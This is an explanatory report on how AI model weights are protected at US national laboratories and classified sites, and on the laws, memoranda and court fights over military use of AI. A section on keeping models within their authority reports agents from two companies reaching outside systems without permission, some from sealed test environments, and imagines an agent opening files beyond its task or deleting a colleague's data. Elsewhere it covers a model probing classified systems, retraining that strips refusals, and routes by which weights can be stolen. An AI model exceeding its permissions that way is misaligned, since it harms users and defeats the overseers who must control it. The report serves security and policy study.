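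It is less clear which network Venado was on that day. *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025), dated 15 May, described the machine as moving to a classified network. In late August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said the move had happened "earlier this year". Vox dates it to August and reports that scientists used the model for a wide range of research before then. If Vox is right, the weights of one of OpenAI's best models spent up to three months on a machine outside the classified network, and the armed escort protected them only in transit. The risk may have been modest, because Vox also reports that the laboratory's computers had no connection to the wider internet.

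Public accounts describe how the model weights were taken to Los Alamos and the network they run on, but little else. The laboratory's August announcement and OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) both confirm that OpenAI's models run on Venado. Neither explains how the laboratory stores the weights, who can copy them, what it logs or how it will delete them. Usual practice at classified sites suggests how the laboratory handles these matters, though it may have done some things differently.

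A courier carries the model weights on a drive in a briefcase because a classified network has no connection over which to download them. A company would normally encrypt the drive and send the key separately. This protects the weights more than the briefcase does, because anyone who stole the drive would get only scrambled data.

Staff first connect a new drive to an isolated computer and scan it for malicious software. The military learned to be strict about this in 2008, when a flash drive plugged into a laptop in the Middle East spread a foreign intelligence service's program across classified and unclassified networks. Staff then calculate a checksum, a short string derived from the whole file, and compare it with one the company sent by another channel. A match shows that nobody changed the file in transit, but the company's own copy could still have contained a fault or a hidden backdoor.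 Some older model file formats can also run commands when opened, so a careful site converts the weights to a format that can hold only numbers.

Encryption protects the weights on disk, but GPUs need them unencrypted to run the model. Each group of chips that serves the model therefore holds the unencrypted weights in memory, where an administrator with full control of the system could copy them. Some recent GPUs can shield their memory from the rest of the server, so fewer people could copy the weights.

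Scientists at Los Alamos, Sandia and Livermore query the model from their desktop computers. "Disconnected" here means cut off from the internet. Encrypted lines link the three laboratories, so poor security at a site in California could expose a machine in New Mexico.

Operators of classified systems normally log who signed in, which files each person opened and what they copied. Since OpenAI's uncleared staff can't see conversations about weapons work, the laboratory's own security staff would have to notice if, for example, an engineer asked about warhead parts unrelated to his job.

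A sealed model also goes out of date, and each new version needs another delivery and another round of checks. On 28 August, Los Alamos called o3 OpenAI's latest reasoning model, although OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier. However, scientists can repeat a calculation months later with exactly the same model, which is often impossible with a commercial service.

Deletion is the step a company can verify least. OpenAI will probably have to take the laboratory's word that no copy of its weights survives on a backup tape. Security rules generally treat a drive as classified once someone has connected it to a classified system, so the laboratory can't just return it. NSA guidance calls for grinding solid-state drives into particles about two millimeters across. The average supercomputer now lasts around three to five years, according to Vox, so deletion will soon become an issue for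 Venado.

The laboratories also transfer the weights of models they train themselves. Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore have jointly trained a prototype language model without pooling their data, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*. Each laboratory trains a copy on its own records, then software averages the three sets of weights and sends the result back for the next round. One memorandum of understanding sets the rules for these transfers. The documents stay at each laboratory, but the shared weights still carry traces of them, so the laboratories have to guard the weights about as carefully as the documents.

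### Rules for the room, the computer and the cloud

Intelligence Community Directive 705 governs the construction of SCIFs. Under its technical specifications, walls must run from true floor to true ceiling and muffle speech enough that nobody outside can understand it. The door needs an approved combination lock, and sensors must detect intruders when the room is empty. Ducts with openings larger than 96 square inches normally need steel bars to keep people from crawling through. An official also reviews whether someone outside could pick up stray electronic signals from the equipment, a problem code-named TEMPEST. The owner must also guard the site during construction, when it is easiest to hide a microphone in the walls.

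These rules are easier to meet in an office than in a data center. Liquid-cooled racks need large pipes, heavy power cables and a steady supply of spare parts, and the accrediting official must be satisfied that every opening and delivery is secure. The Defense Department would face these problems at several sites under the AI Arsenal. Its budget request, as quoted by DefenseScoop, describes the buildings as "hardened", which could mean protected against bombs, electromagnetic pulses or hackers.

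A SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility) protects intelligence. The Energy Department protects nuclear weapons data under its own physical security orders, using guarded areas and vaults, so a classified machine at Los Alamos does not have to be in a SCIF.

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act makes each agency responsible for protecting its own computer systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than 1,000 safeguards, or controls, in Special Publication 800-53, ranging from two-factor login to staff screening. For classified systems, agencies follow an instruction called CNSSI 1253, under which they rate the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause as low, moderate or high, and choose controls to match.

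Assessors check the security controls, and a senior official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and sign an authorization to operate. The official may sign despite known flaws if there is a plan to fix them. Authorizations have traditionally lasted up to three years, and the Defense Department announced a faster process in September 2025. A new model can count as a change that requires another review. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security tells agencies to provide frontier models "without delay", which will put pressure on the officials who sign authorizations.

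NIST is writing additional sets of controls for AI systems, including controls to protect weights and training data, which the general catalogue barely covers. The project began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems and is now called Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, so documents about it may appear under either name.

When a company runs the computers, the Defense Department sorts its cloud services by impact level. Levels 1 and 3 no longer exist.

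| Impact level | Information the service may hold |
|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and other data of low sensitivity |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as export-controlled designs |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including unclassified national security systems |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret |

Top Secret cloud regions go through the intelligence agencies' own approval process. Level 6 combines four sets of requirements, according to the *SL5 Control Catalog*: the strictest tier of FedRAMP (the government-wide approval programme for cloud services), CNSSI 1253, a supplement for classified information, and the Defense Department's additions to FedRAMP. If two conflict, the one later in this list prevails.

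All these rules sort systems by the classification of the data they hold. A company's model is usually unclassified, however much it cost, so the rules protect its weights mainly because they are stored alongside classified data.

### RAND's five levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the Defense Department, proposed five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They looked at 38 distinct ways to steal weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each one, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, the security company that co-author Dan Lahav runs. They then defined each level by the strongest attacker that a site should be able to stop.

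| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, a few weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
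| SL5 | The same agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

The report also suggests measures for each level, but it defines the levels by the kind of attacker a site can stop. A site could adopt every suggested SL4 measure and still fall short of SL4 if a foreign agency found an easy way in.

People in AI security now use "SL5", short for Security Level 5, to mean the hardest security target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) keeps the RAND definition and argues that AI data centers need their own standards, which must let researchers get work done and be easy to update. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project to write a technical plan for reaching that level, with more than 50 participants, including AI companies, data center operators and chip providers.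 Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program covering hardware, software, staff and facilities, so that the government and companies have the option of SL5 if it becomes strategically important. This implies that they did not have that option when he wrote.

### Which level a SCIF would reach

Agencies do not publish assessments of their classified sites, so any rating is a judgment. A well-run SCIF with a sealed network probably reaches SL4 against outsiders, because most remote attacks fail without a connection and breaking into a guarded federal building is a last resort. The record against insiders is much worse, and RAND includes insiders among the attackers a site must stop to reach SL3. Each level also requires a site to stop all weaker attackers, so a single dishonest administrator could put an otherwise excellent site below SL3.

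In 2016, a CIA employee stole a large part of the agency's collection of hacking tools, which WikiLeaks later published. The agency's inquiry found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that controls on removable drives were ineffective. It estimated the theft at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, a range that would include a terabyte of model weights.

The size of the weights file can also help protect it. If 1,000 scientists each receive 100 replies a day from a model, at three kilobytes a reply, the total is 300 megabytes a day, which a line limited to 100 kilobits per second can easily carry. The same line would take about two and a half years to carry a terabyte of weights. Designers of SL5 facilities therefore propose physical limits on how much data can leave the area that holds the weights, so that a thief who defeats every other control still can't get the file out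 quickly. SCIF rules don't include such a limit. Adding one to Venado would be hard, because physicists also use the machine for simulations with very large outputs.

The *SL5 Control Catalog* starts from impact level 6, the Defense Department's standard for Secret cloud services, and adds controls to it. The catalog evidently treats that standard as a sensible base that leaves gaps.

Some evidence suggests that accredited systems have flaws their assessors missed or accepted. Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026), a second-hand account from a partisan outlet, relays an Associated Press report in which an unnamed US official said Anthropic's Mythos model found weaknesses in sensitive government systems during a test. At a Senate hearing in June, Senator Mark Warner said that, according to the head of the NSA, Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within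 hours. The official's version is much milder, since a tester can find a weakness without exploiting it. Neither version gives the conditions of the test, and it would matter a great deal whether the model started with an account on the network.

The security level at Los Alamos may have mattered less for o3 than it seems, because OpenAI was serving the same model to the public from commercial data centers, and a thief would have gone wherever the weights were easiest to reach. The laboratory's security did more to protect scientists' questions and data. Security at the government site matters more for the weights when a laboratory trains a model on classified records or a company supplies an unreleased one, because the site may then hold the only copy worth stealing, or the least protected one.

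### Chips and their supply

NVIDIA and AMD design their GPUs in the United States but have them made mainly in Taiwan. The Defense Department accredits trusted factories for some military electronics, but that programme does not cover the Taiwanese plants. Laboratories cannot rely on inspection either, because NVIDIA's Blackwell GPU has 208 billion transistors and checking a chip against its design would destroy it. Buyers therefore order directly from the manufacturer, track each shipment, and set machines to reject firmware without the maker's digital signature.

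An isolated network limits the harm from some kinds of chip tampering. A chip that secretly collected data would have no easy way to send it out, but one that made rare, deliberate errors would be more dangerous for warhead simulations. Weapons scientists can guard against such errors by running the same problem on machines with chips from different makers. The laboratories can do this because El Capitan uses AMD chips and Venado uses NVIDIA's.

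Congress has focused mainly on Chinese parts. Starting in December 2027, a 2022 law will bar agencies from buying products that contain chips from three Chinese manufacturers. China's internet regulator, in turn, summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 to explain whether chips sold in China could be tracked or shut down remotely. NVIDIA denied that its chips have any such feature.

Laboratory managers pay less attention to chip tampering than to chip shortages. Sandia is testing NextSilicon chips as an alternative to NVIDIA's. According to Republic World, the chips passed a set of general supercomputing tests in a system assembled by Penguin Solutions, and the laboratory was to decide in the fall whether to try them on problems closer to its nuclear work. A second supplier eases a shortage, but it also means security staff must check another company, factory and set of firmware.

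### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security. Much of it concerns adoption and use. Its main security rule is that no company or adversary may be able to disable, degrade or block an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to ensure this "through contractual clauses or other means".

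Weights on a sealed government machine nearly meet that rule already, because OpenAI has no connection to Venado through which it could switch o3 off. A model in an Amazon-run classified region fits the rule less easily, because a contract can forbid the company to withdraw the service but can't remove its physical ability to do so. A strict reading of the rule would therefore favor government-owned machines, but the words "contractual clauses" make it more likely that a clause in a cloud contract is enough.

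The memorandum also set several security tasks. The dates below are counted from the day of signing.

| Due | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 | A classified annex on sensitive national security issues |
| 3 September 2026 | A plan for access to advanced computing, including high-security AI facilities and a range for testing AI |
| 3 October 2026 | Partnerships with willing companies to protect their most advanced AI |
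| 3 October 2026 | Exchanges through which agencies can share data and models across separate secure networks |
| 3 October 2026 | A joint strategy with baseline AI security practices, submitted for review |
| 3 October 2026 | Standard methods for testing high-security AI systems, submitted for review |

Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) summarizes the memo as directing agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries. The memo requires less for companies' own models and buildings. Agencies must set up partnerships with companies that want them, but companies that decline have no new security duties. The help agencies offer "may include" threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, assistance with vetting staff, and better physical and cyber security for data centers. The partnerships are also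 to address malicious distillation, in which an attacker trains a rival model on a better model's answers without access to its weights.

The exchange of models between networks is in tension with the other protections. RAND's advice for protecting weights begins with keeping fewer copies on fewer systems. An exchange that many agencies can reach would spare each of them an armed delivery, but it would also create more places from which someone could take a model. Its designers could reduce the risk by letting agencies query a central copy, although the memorandum does not specify this.

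None of the tasks in the public text deals with chip supply, although the opening section promises a supply chain that nobody can cut in wartime. The annex might include such tasks. Outsiders will also struggle to tell whether the baseline practices were delivered on time, since four White House officials review them before publication.

### What Congress has required

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, has the most specific legal requirements for model security. Section 1512 requires a Defense Department-wide policy on the security of AI systems throughout their working lives. The policy must cover threats including model tampering and extraction, data leaks, prompts designed to make a model misbehave, and files that run hidden code when loaded.

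Section 1513 requires the department to write a framework of physical and cyber security standards for the AI it buys, covering insiders, tampering, theft and the supply chain. The technology covered includes source code, training data and the numerical parameters (weights) of trained models. The department must then write the framework into its contracts with suppliers, building on the cybersecurity rules that defense contractors already follow.

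Neither provision applies directly to Venado, because Los Alamos belongs to the Energy Department. A company selling the Defense Department a model for a classified cluster would eventually have to protect the copies on its own servers as well, which would address the weakness in how o3 was protected. The requirements do not bind a vendor until they are in a signed contract. Section 1513 also does not adopt RAND's security levels or any other test of whether a site could withstand a foreign intelligence service.

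### Keeping a model within its authority

The measures described so far protect models from people. Agencies now also want AI agents that can run programs, open files and send commands to other systems. An agent can exceed its instructions even if its weights are secure. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had reached outside systems without permission, in some cases from test environments that were supposed to be sealed.

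A classified network would make that failure harder because it has no internet connection, but it would do much less to prevent harm inside the network. If a physicist asked an agent on Venado to speed up a simulation and the agent worked under her account, it could open every file she can, including ones the job doesn't require. It might also delete a colleague's shared data to free up space. The guards, locks and encryption could all work as intended without preventing this, and the logs would show only authorized actions by an authorized user.

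The security rules for people don't transfer well to AI models either. The government investigates an employee's past before granting a clearance, but a model has no past to investigate, so the government would have to rely on test results. Need-to-know depends on someone understanding which information a job requires, but an AI agent may decide on its own which files look relevant.

The memorandum's definition of "AI security" covers confidentiality, integrity and availability, the traditional aims of computer security. It treats authority separately, under "controllability", meaning the ability to monitor a system and correct it. Its main instruction there is for agencies to prioritise research, which fairly reflects how little settled practice exists. Ordinary precautions would still help. Administrators can give each agent its own account with fewer permissions than its user has, require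 a person to approve deletions and transfers, and keep logs that the agent can't edit.

Someone also has to be able to shut down a model that behaves strangely. With a commercial service, the developer can watch for such behavior and withdraw the model within minutes. On a sealed network the developer sees nothing, and the memorandum bars vendors from disabling a system, which rules out a remote off switch. The laboratory's own staff must recognize the problem and shut the model down, with help from any of the developer's few cleared employees they can reach.

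## Rules on what the military and spy agencies may do with the models

Laws, presidential orders, department directives and contract terms limit what authorized users may ask a model to do, while guards, sealed networks and access lists control only who can reach it. Few of the laws mention AI. The table ranks the rules by legal force, strongest first.

| Rule | Who can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
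| Constitution | The amendment process, though courts decide what it means | Fourth Amendment ban on unreasonable searches |
| Statutes and ratified treaties | Congress, or for treaties the president and Senate | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Geneva Conventions |
| Presidential orders and memoranda | The president, at any time | June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security |
| Defense Department directives | The secretary or deputy secretary | Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons |
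| Contract terms | The agency and the company together | A vendor's usage policy |

A lower rule can be stricter than a higher one, but it can't permit what the higher one forbids. The main disputes of 2026 were about how much stricter than the law the lower rules should be, and whether a company may write any of them.

### What the law requires

A provision in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 deals more directly with AI and nuclear weapons than any other statute. In it, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that "positive human actions" carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The provision sets no penalty for violating this policy. It also focuses on carrying out the decision, so it arguably would not cover a model that influenced the decision itself, for example by judging whether a radar signal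 was an incoming missile.

The law of war applies to any attack, whatever tools the attacker uses. Commanders must distinguish civilians from combatants, must not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and must take feasible precautions. The Defense Department holds that these duties fall on people, not weapons, so an officer can't shift responsibility to the software. But the law does not specify how thoroughly an officer must check a model's recommendation, and a court or investigator would have to decide after the fact whether relying on it was reasonable.

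Surveillance law mostly governs how agencies collect information. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act generally requires a court order before an agency wiretaps someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes. Executive Order 12333 and procedures approved by the attorney general restrict what intelligence agencies may keep and share about Americans. The rules are much looser for data that an agency can buy, such as phone location records from commercial brokers. When analysts had to read such records themselves, the shortage of analysts limited how many an agency could review. A large cluster running a good language model could remove that limit without anyone breaking a law.

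### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023, is its main rule on weapons that choose their own targets. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) gives a nearly identical definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross, and contrasts such weapons with remotely piloted drones and with systems that only recommend a target. Palantir's Maven system is therefore outside the definition as long as a person decides to strike.

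The directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", with the appropriate level depending on the weapon and the situation. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Before development, most new autonomous weapons need approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They need approval again before use in the field, when the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. Some systems are exempt from these senior reviews, such as human-supervised defenses that shoot down missiles aimed at a ship or base. The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews for urgent military need, but not the legal review.

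President Trump's June memorandum gave the Defense Department 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive, and requires a new review every year. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), thought the update might radically change the American approach to AI in war. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for a smaller update to definitions that nobody agrees on. Officials were still revising the text in late September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian summary of a Washington Post report.

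According to the same report, American and Russian negotiators pressed for about 15 hours at United Nations talks in Geneva in early September to weaken a draft text on autonomous weapons. Negotiators removed requirements that a person verify targets identified by AI before a strike and that the systems work predictably and reliably. This hints at the direction of US policy, though a government may reject an international rule it follows at home. But on 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply such systems across the military, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Its commander, a four-star officer, will want the revised directive to be permissive.

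### The 2024 and 2026 memoranda compared

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024) came with a separate rulebook, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework listed forbidden uses and "high-impact" uses that agencies could pursue only with extra precautions. The June 2026 memorandum rescinded the Biden memorandum and its "associated guidance", which includes the framework. The table compares the framework with the public text of the new memorandum.

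| Subject | October 2024 framework | June 2026 memorandum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | No unlawful suppression of speech or of the right to a lawyer | No use of AI to censor free speech | Kept in part |
| Surveillance | No tracking of people solely for exercising their rights | No "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" | Replaced by a reference to existing law |
| Discrimination | No unlawful disadvantage by race, sex, religion and similar traits, and no guessing such traits from biometrics alone | No matching clause, but a ban on embedding "ideological bias" | Dropped, with a different rule added |
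| Emotions | No inferring a person's emotional state without a lawful, justified reason | None | Dropped |
| Civilian casualty estimates | Only with rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff | General duty to test AI systems | Dropped as a specific limit |
| Immigration and asylum | AI may not make the final decision | None | Dropped |
| Intelligence reports | Readers must get a warning if a report rests solely on AI | None | Dropped |
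| Nuclear weapons | A human stays "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision | None | Dropped |
| High-impact uses | Risk assessment, realistic tests, independent evaluation where practicable, human oversight | Officials to write a new governance policy by 3 September 2026 | Replaced, contents left open |
| Autonomous weapons | Left to directive 3000.09 | Left to the directive, which the department must update | Kept, under revision |
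| Responsibility | Human chain of command | Commanders and agency heads remain accountable | Kept |
| Vendors | None | No company may be able to disable or secretly alter a system the military depends on | New |

Several of the dropped clauses banned only what was already illegal, so dropping them changes little. Agencies still may not discriminate unlawfully, for example. The clauses on emotions, casualty estimates, intelligence reports and nuclear decisions went beyond the law, and none of them appears in the public text. The nuclear clause was wider than the statute because it covered the information that reaches the president as well as the execution of an order. A classified annex due in September may restore some of these limits. The military's longstanding rules on handling and launching nuclear weapons, which require people to act together, don't depend on either memorandum.

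The biggest uncertainty is how closely the new governance policy will follow the rules for civilian agencies. Under the memorandum, its drafters must stay close to those rules "to the extent appropriate". The civilian rules require testing, impact assessment and human oversight for high-impact AI, so a policy that followed them faithfully would bring back much of the 2024 framework's procedure, while a looser version might bring back very little. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, took the pessimistic view and accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

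The 2024 framework also had weaknesses. It let agencies waive the required precautions, gave nobody a right to sue, and lasted about 19 months before a single sentence ended it. A revised Department of Homeland Security directive now lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, "including prohibited uses of AI", within the limits of law and government-wide policy. The officer must document the reasons. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the directive also covers the department's intelligence offices.

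### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to add its own limits by contract. Most of what follows comes from the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers with a looser usage policy than the commercial one. By January 2026, the policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At the time, the department did not treat these limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025,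 an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform for AI tools. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to include the same term, worded as "any lawful use", in all its contracts for AI services. The term lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, even if the vendor's own policy forbids it.

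Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On surveillance, the company thought a promise to obey the law was not enough, because AI made possible things "that existing law was not written to address". On weapons, it argued that Claude was not reliable enough for a task where mistakes kill people. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another vendor.

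Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the model without restrictions. Together, the threats imply that Anthropic is both dangerous and indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

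The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Under Secretary Emil Michael was still emailing Amodei contract language with the note "I think we are very close here."

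### Two courts reached opposite results

Hegseth issued the designation under two procurement laws, and challenges under the two laws go to different courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The company sued in both courts on 9 March.

In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August. Anthropic won four of its five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond. She also held that section 3252 of title 10, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, did not apply to Anthropic. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other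 "black box" model, so its case depended on distrust of the company. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose a different vendor.

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the other designation, made under section 4713 of title 41. In April it refused to suspend the designation, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. At the May hearing, two judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust were reason enough for the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

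On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the department. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that officials "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department considered authorized. He accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but held that what matters under the law is "what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

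The judges were partly answering different questions. Lin asked whether Anthropic could interfere with a model the government already had, and the evidence was that it could not. The Washington majority looked at what the company builds into a model before delivery, when a vendor clearly has influence. But every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's reasoning the label could fit any of them. Anthropic makes roughly this argument in its request for a rehearing, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

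The Washington ruling lets the Defense Department remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it on department work, but does not bar other agencies from using it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, with support from former CIA director Leon Panetta and others (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would rehear the case because it had reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018. The request was still pending, so the section 4713 designation remained in force at the start of December.

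### The ban in practice, and the other companies

The military could not stop using Claude immediately. In late March it was still using the model to support the bombing campaign in Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports that the NSA had begun to deploy it. In May, officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the agency was still using it.

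The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was running a model from a company that the secretary had labelled a national security risk. The public accounts don't give a legal basis for this. The phase-out period may have covered the use at first. The June memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but it allows waivers of up to a year for needs such as testing or urgent operations, and the NSA may have one. The NSA's use of the model is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

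OpenAI announced a deal with the Defense Department within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". He was criticizing a competitor, and the contract is not available to check his claim. In May 2026 the department reached agreements with several other companies to use their models for classified work. Hegseth's January order covered any contract for AI services, so these agreements presumably contain the any-lawful-use term. Because several suppliers are willing to sign, a company that refuses loses the business without much effect on the department.

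### What a company loses when it hands over the weights

Anthropic could not have enforced its two limits on Claude Gov even if the department had accepted them, because safeguards weaken as a model moves away from the company's own computers.

A company that serves a model from its own computers can enforce its usage policy because it receives every prompt. Its software can flag a user who asks for help with, say, a nerve agent, and block the answer. Staff can read the exchange, suspend the account or withdraw the model.

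The company can instead deliver a copy of the weights to a classified system that someone else runs, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. The company's staff then can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the software can't block anything.

The operator of a classified cloud can still cut off the model, but no outside company can do so on a machine the agency runs itself, such as Venado. The agency may also be able to retrain the model there, if the contract allows it and its staff have the skills. Researchers have found that fairly little extra training can remove a model's refusals.

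| Safeguard | Company's own servers | Copy on a classified cloud | Copy on a government machine, any lawful use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Yes, and the company can update them | Yes, fixed at delivery | Yes, unless the agency retrains the model |
| Live monitoring | By the company | By the agency or cloud operator | By the agency |
| Power to cut off use | Company | Cloud operator or agency | Agency |
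| Usage policy | Contract the company can enforce | Contract the company can't check | None beyond the law |

Trained refusals are the only safeguard built into a model's weights, and they are crude. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this. A model can't distinguish a public health laboratory from a terrorist who claims to work in one. Mass surveillance is even harder for a model to detect, because each request may be as innocent as summarizing a list of phone calls.

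A contract term still has some value when the vendor can't check whether the government follows it. Government lawyers read contracts, and an official who knows of a ban may hesitate or report a breach. The department was determined to remove two sentences, which suggests that its officials expected them to matter. But a company can't complain about a breach it never learns of. If it did learn of one, it could usually win only money from the court that hears claims against the government, not an order to stop.

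The any-lawful-use term removes even this limit, leaving only the law and the government's internal rules. The June memorandum's clause against vendor control makes this arrangement government policy.

### Who reviews and tests the systems

Inside the Defense Department, several offices share the job of checking AI systems, and no single one approves every use.

- **Senior reviewers** under directive 3000.09 examine most autonomous weapons, but not chatbots or planning software.
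- **Military lawyers** review new weapons for compliance with the law of war. A general language model isn't a weapon, so this review may come only when someone builds the model into one.
- **The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation**, an office Congress created in 1983, oversees realistic trials of major weapons programmes and reports to both the secretary and Congress. Hegseth cut it to 46 people in May 2025, about half its previous size.
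- **The Super Intelligence Office** develops methods for testing AI. It is also responsible for Maven, so it promotes some of the systems it helps to assess.
- **The Chief Information Officer** sets cybersecurity rules for software and networks.

For Claude, the department and its cloud providers tested each new version before approving it for operational use. They gave the model prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its answers with set baselines and human responses. Anthropic did not run or supervise the tests. These tests are a sensible way to find out whether a model does its job, but they are much less likely to reveal a hidden backdoor, and they can't show what users will ask for later.

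The most concrete internal rules cover software written with AI. Under guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026, developers remain accountable for code that a model writes, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to safety or security. Teams must also record which models and versions they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. An auditor could check compliance with rules like these far more easily than with a standard such as "appropriate levels of human judgment".

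The standard testing methods that the June memorandum ordered may bring more consistency. But the testers work for the agencies that want the systems.

### Who should set the limits

The government argues that the president and Congress should decide which lawful military uses to allow, because voters elect them and not a software company's executives. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but objects to a vendor selling a critical system while reserving control over its lawful military uses. The government also has practical worries. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the department could call the company for real-time exceptions to its limits. No commander could accept that during an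 attack. If every supplier set its own limits, officers would also have to remember which tasks each one allows.

This argument is strong against letting vendors veto operations but weaker against the two limits, which Anthropic proposed before any sale and the department could have refused by buying elsewhere.

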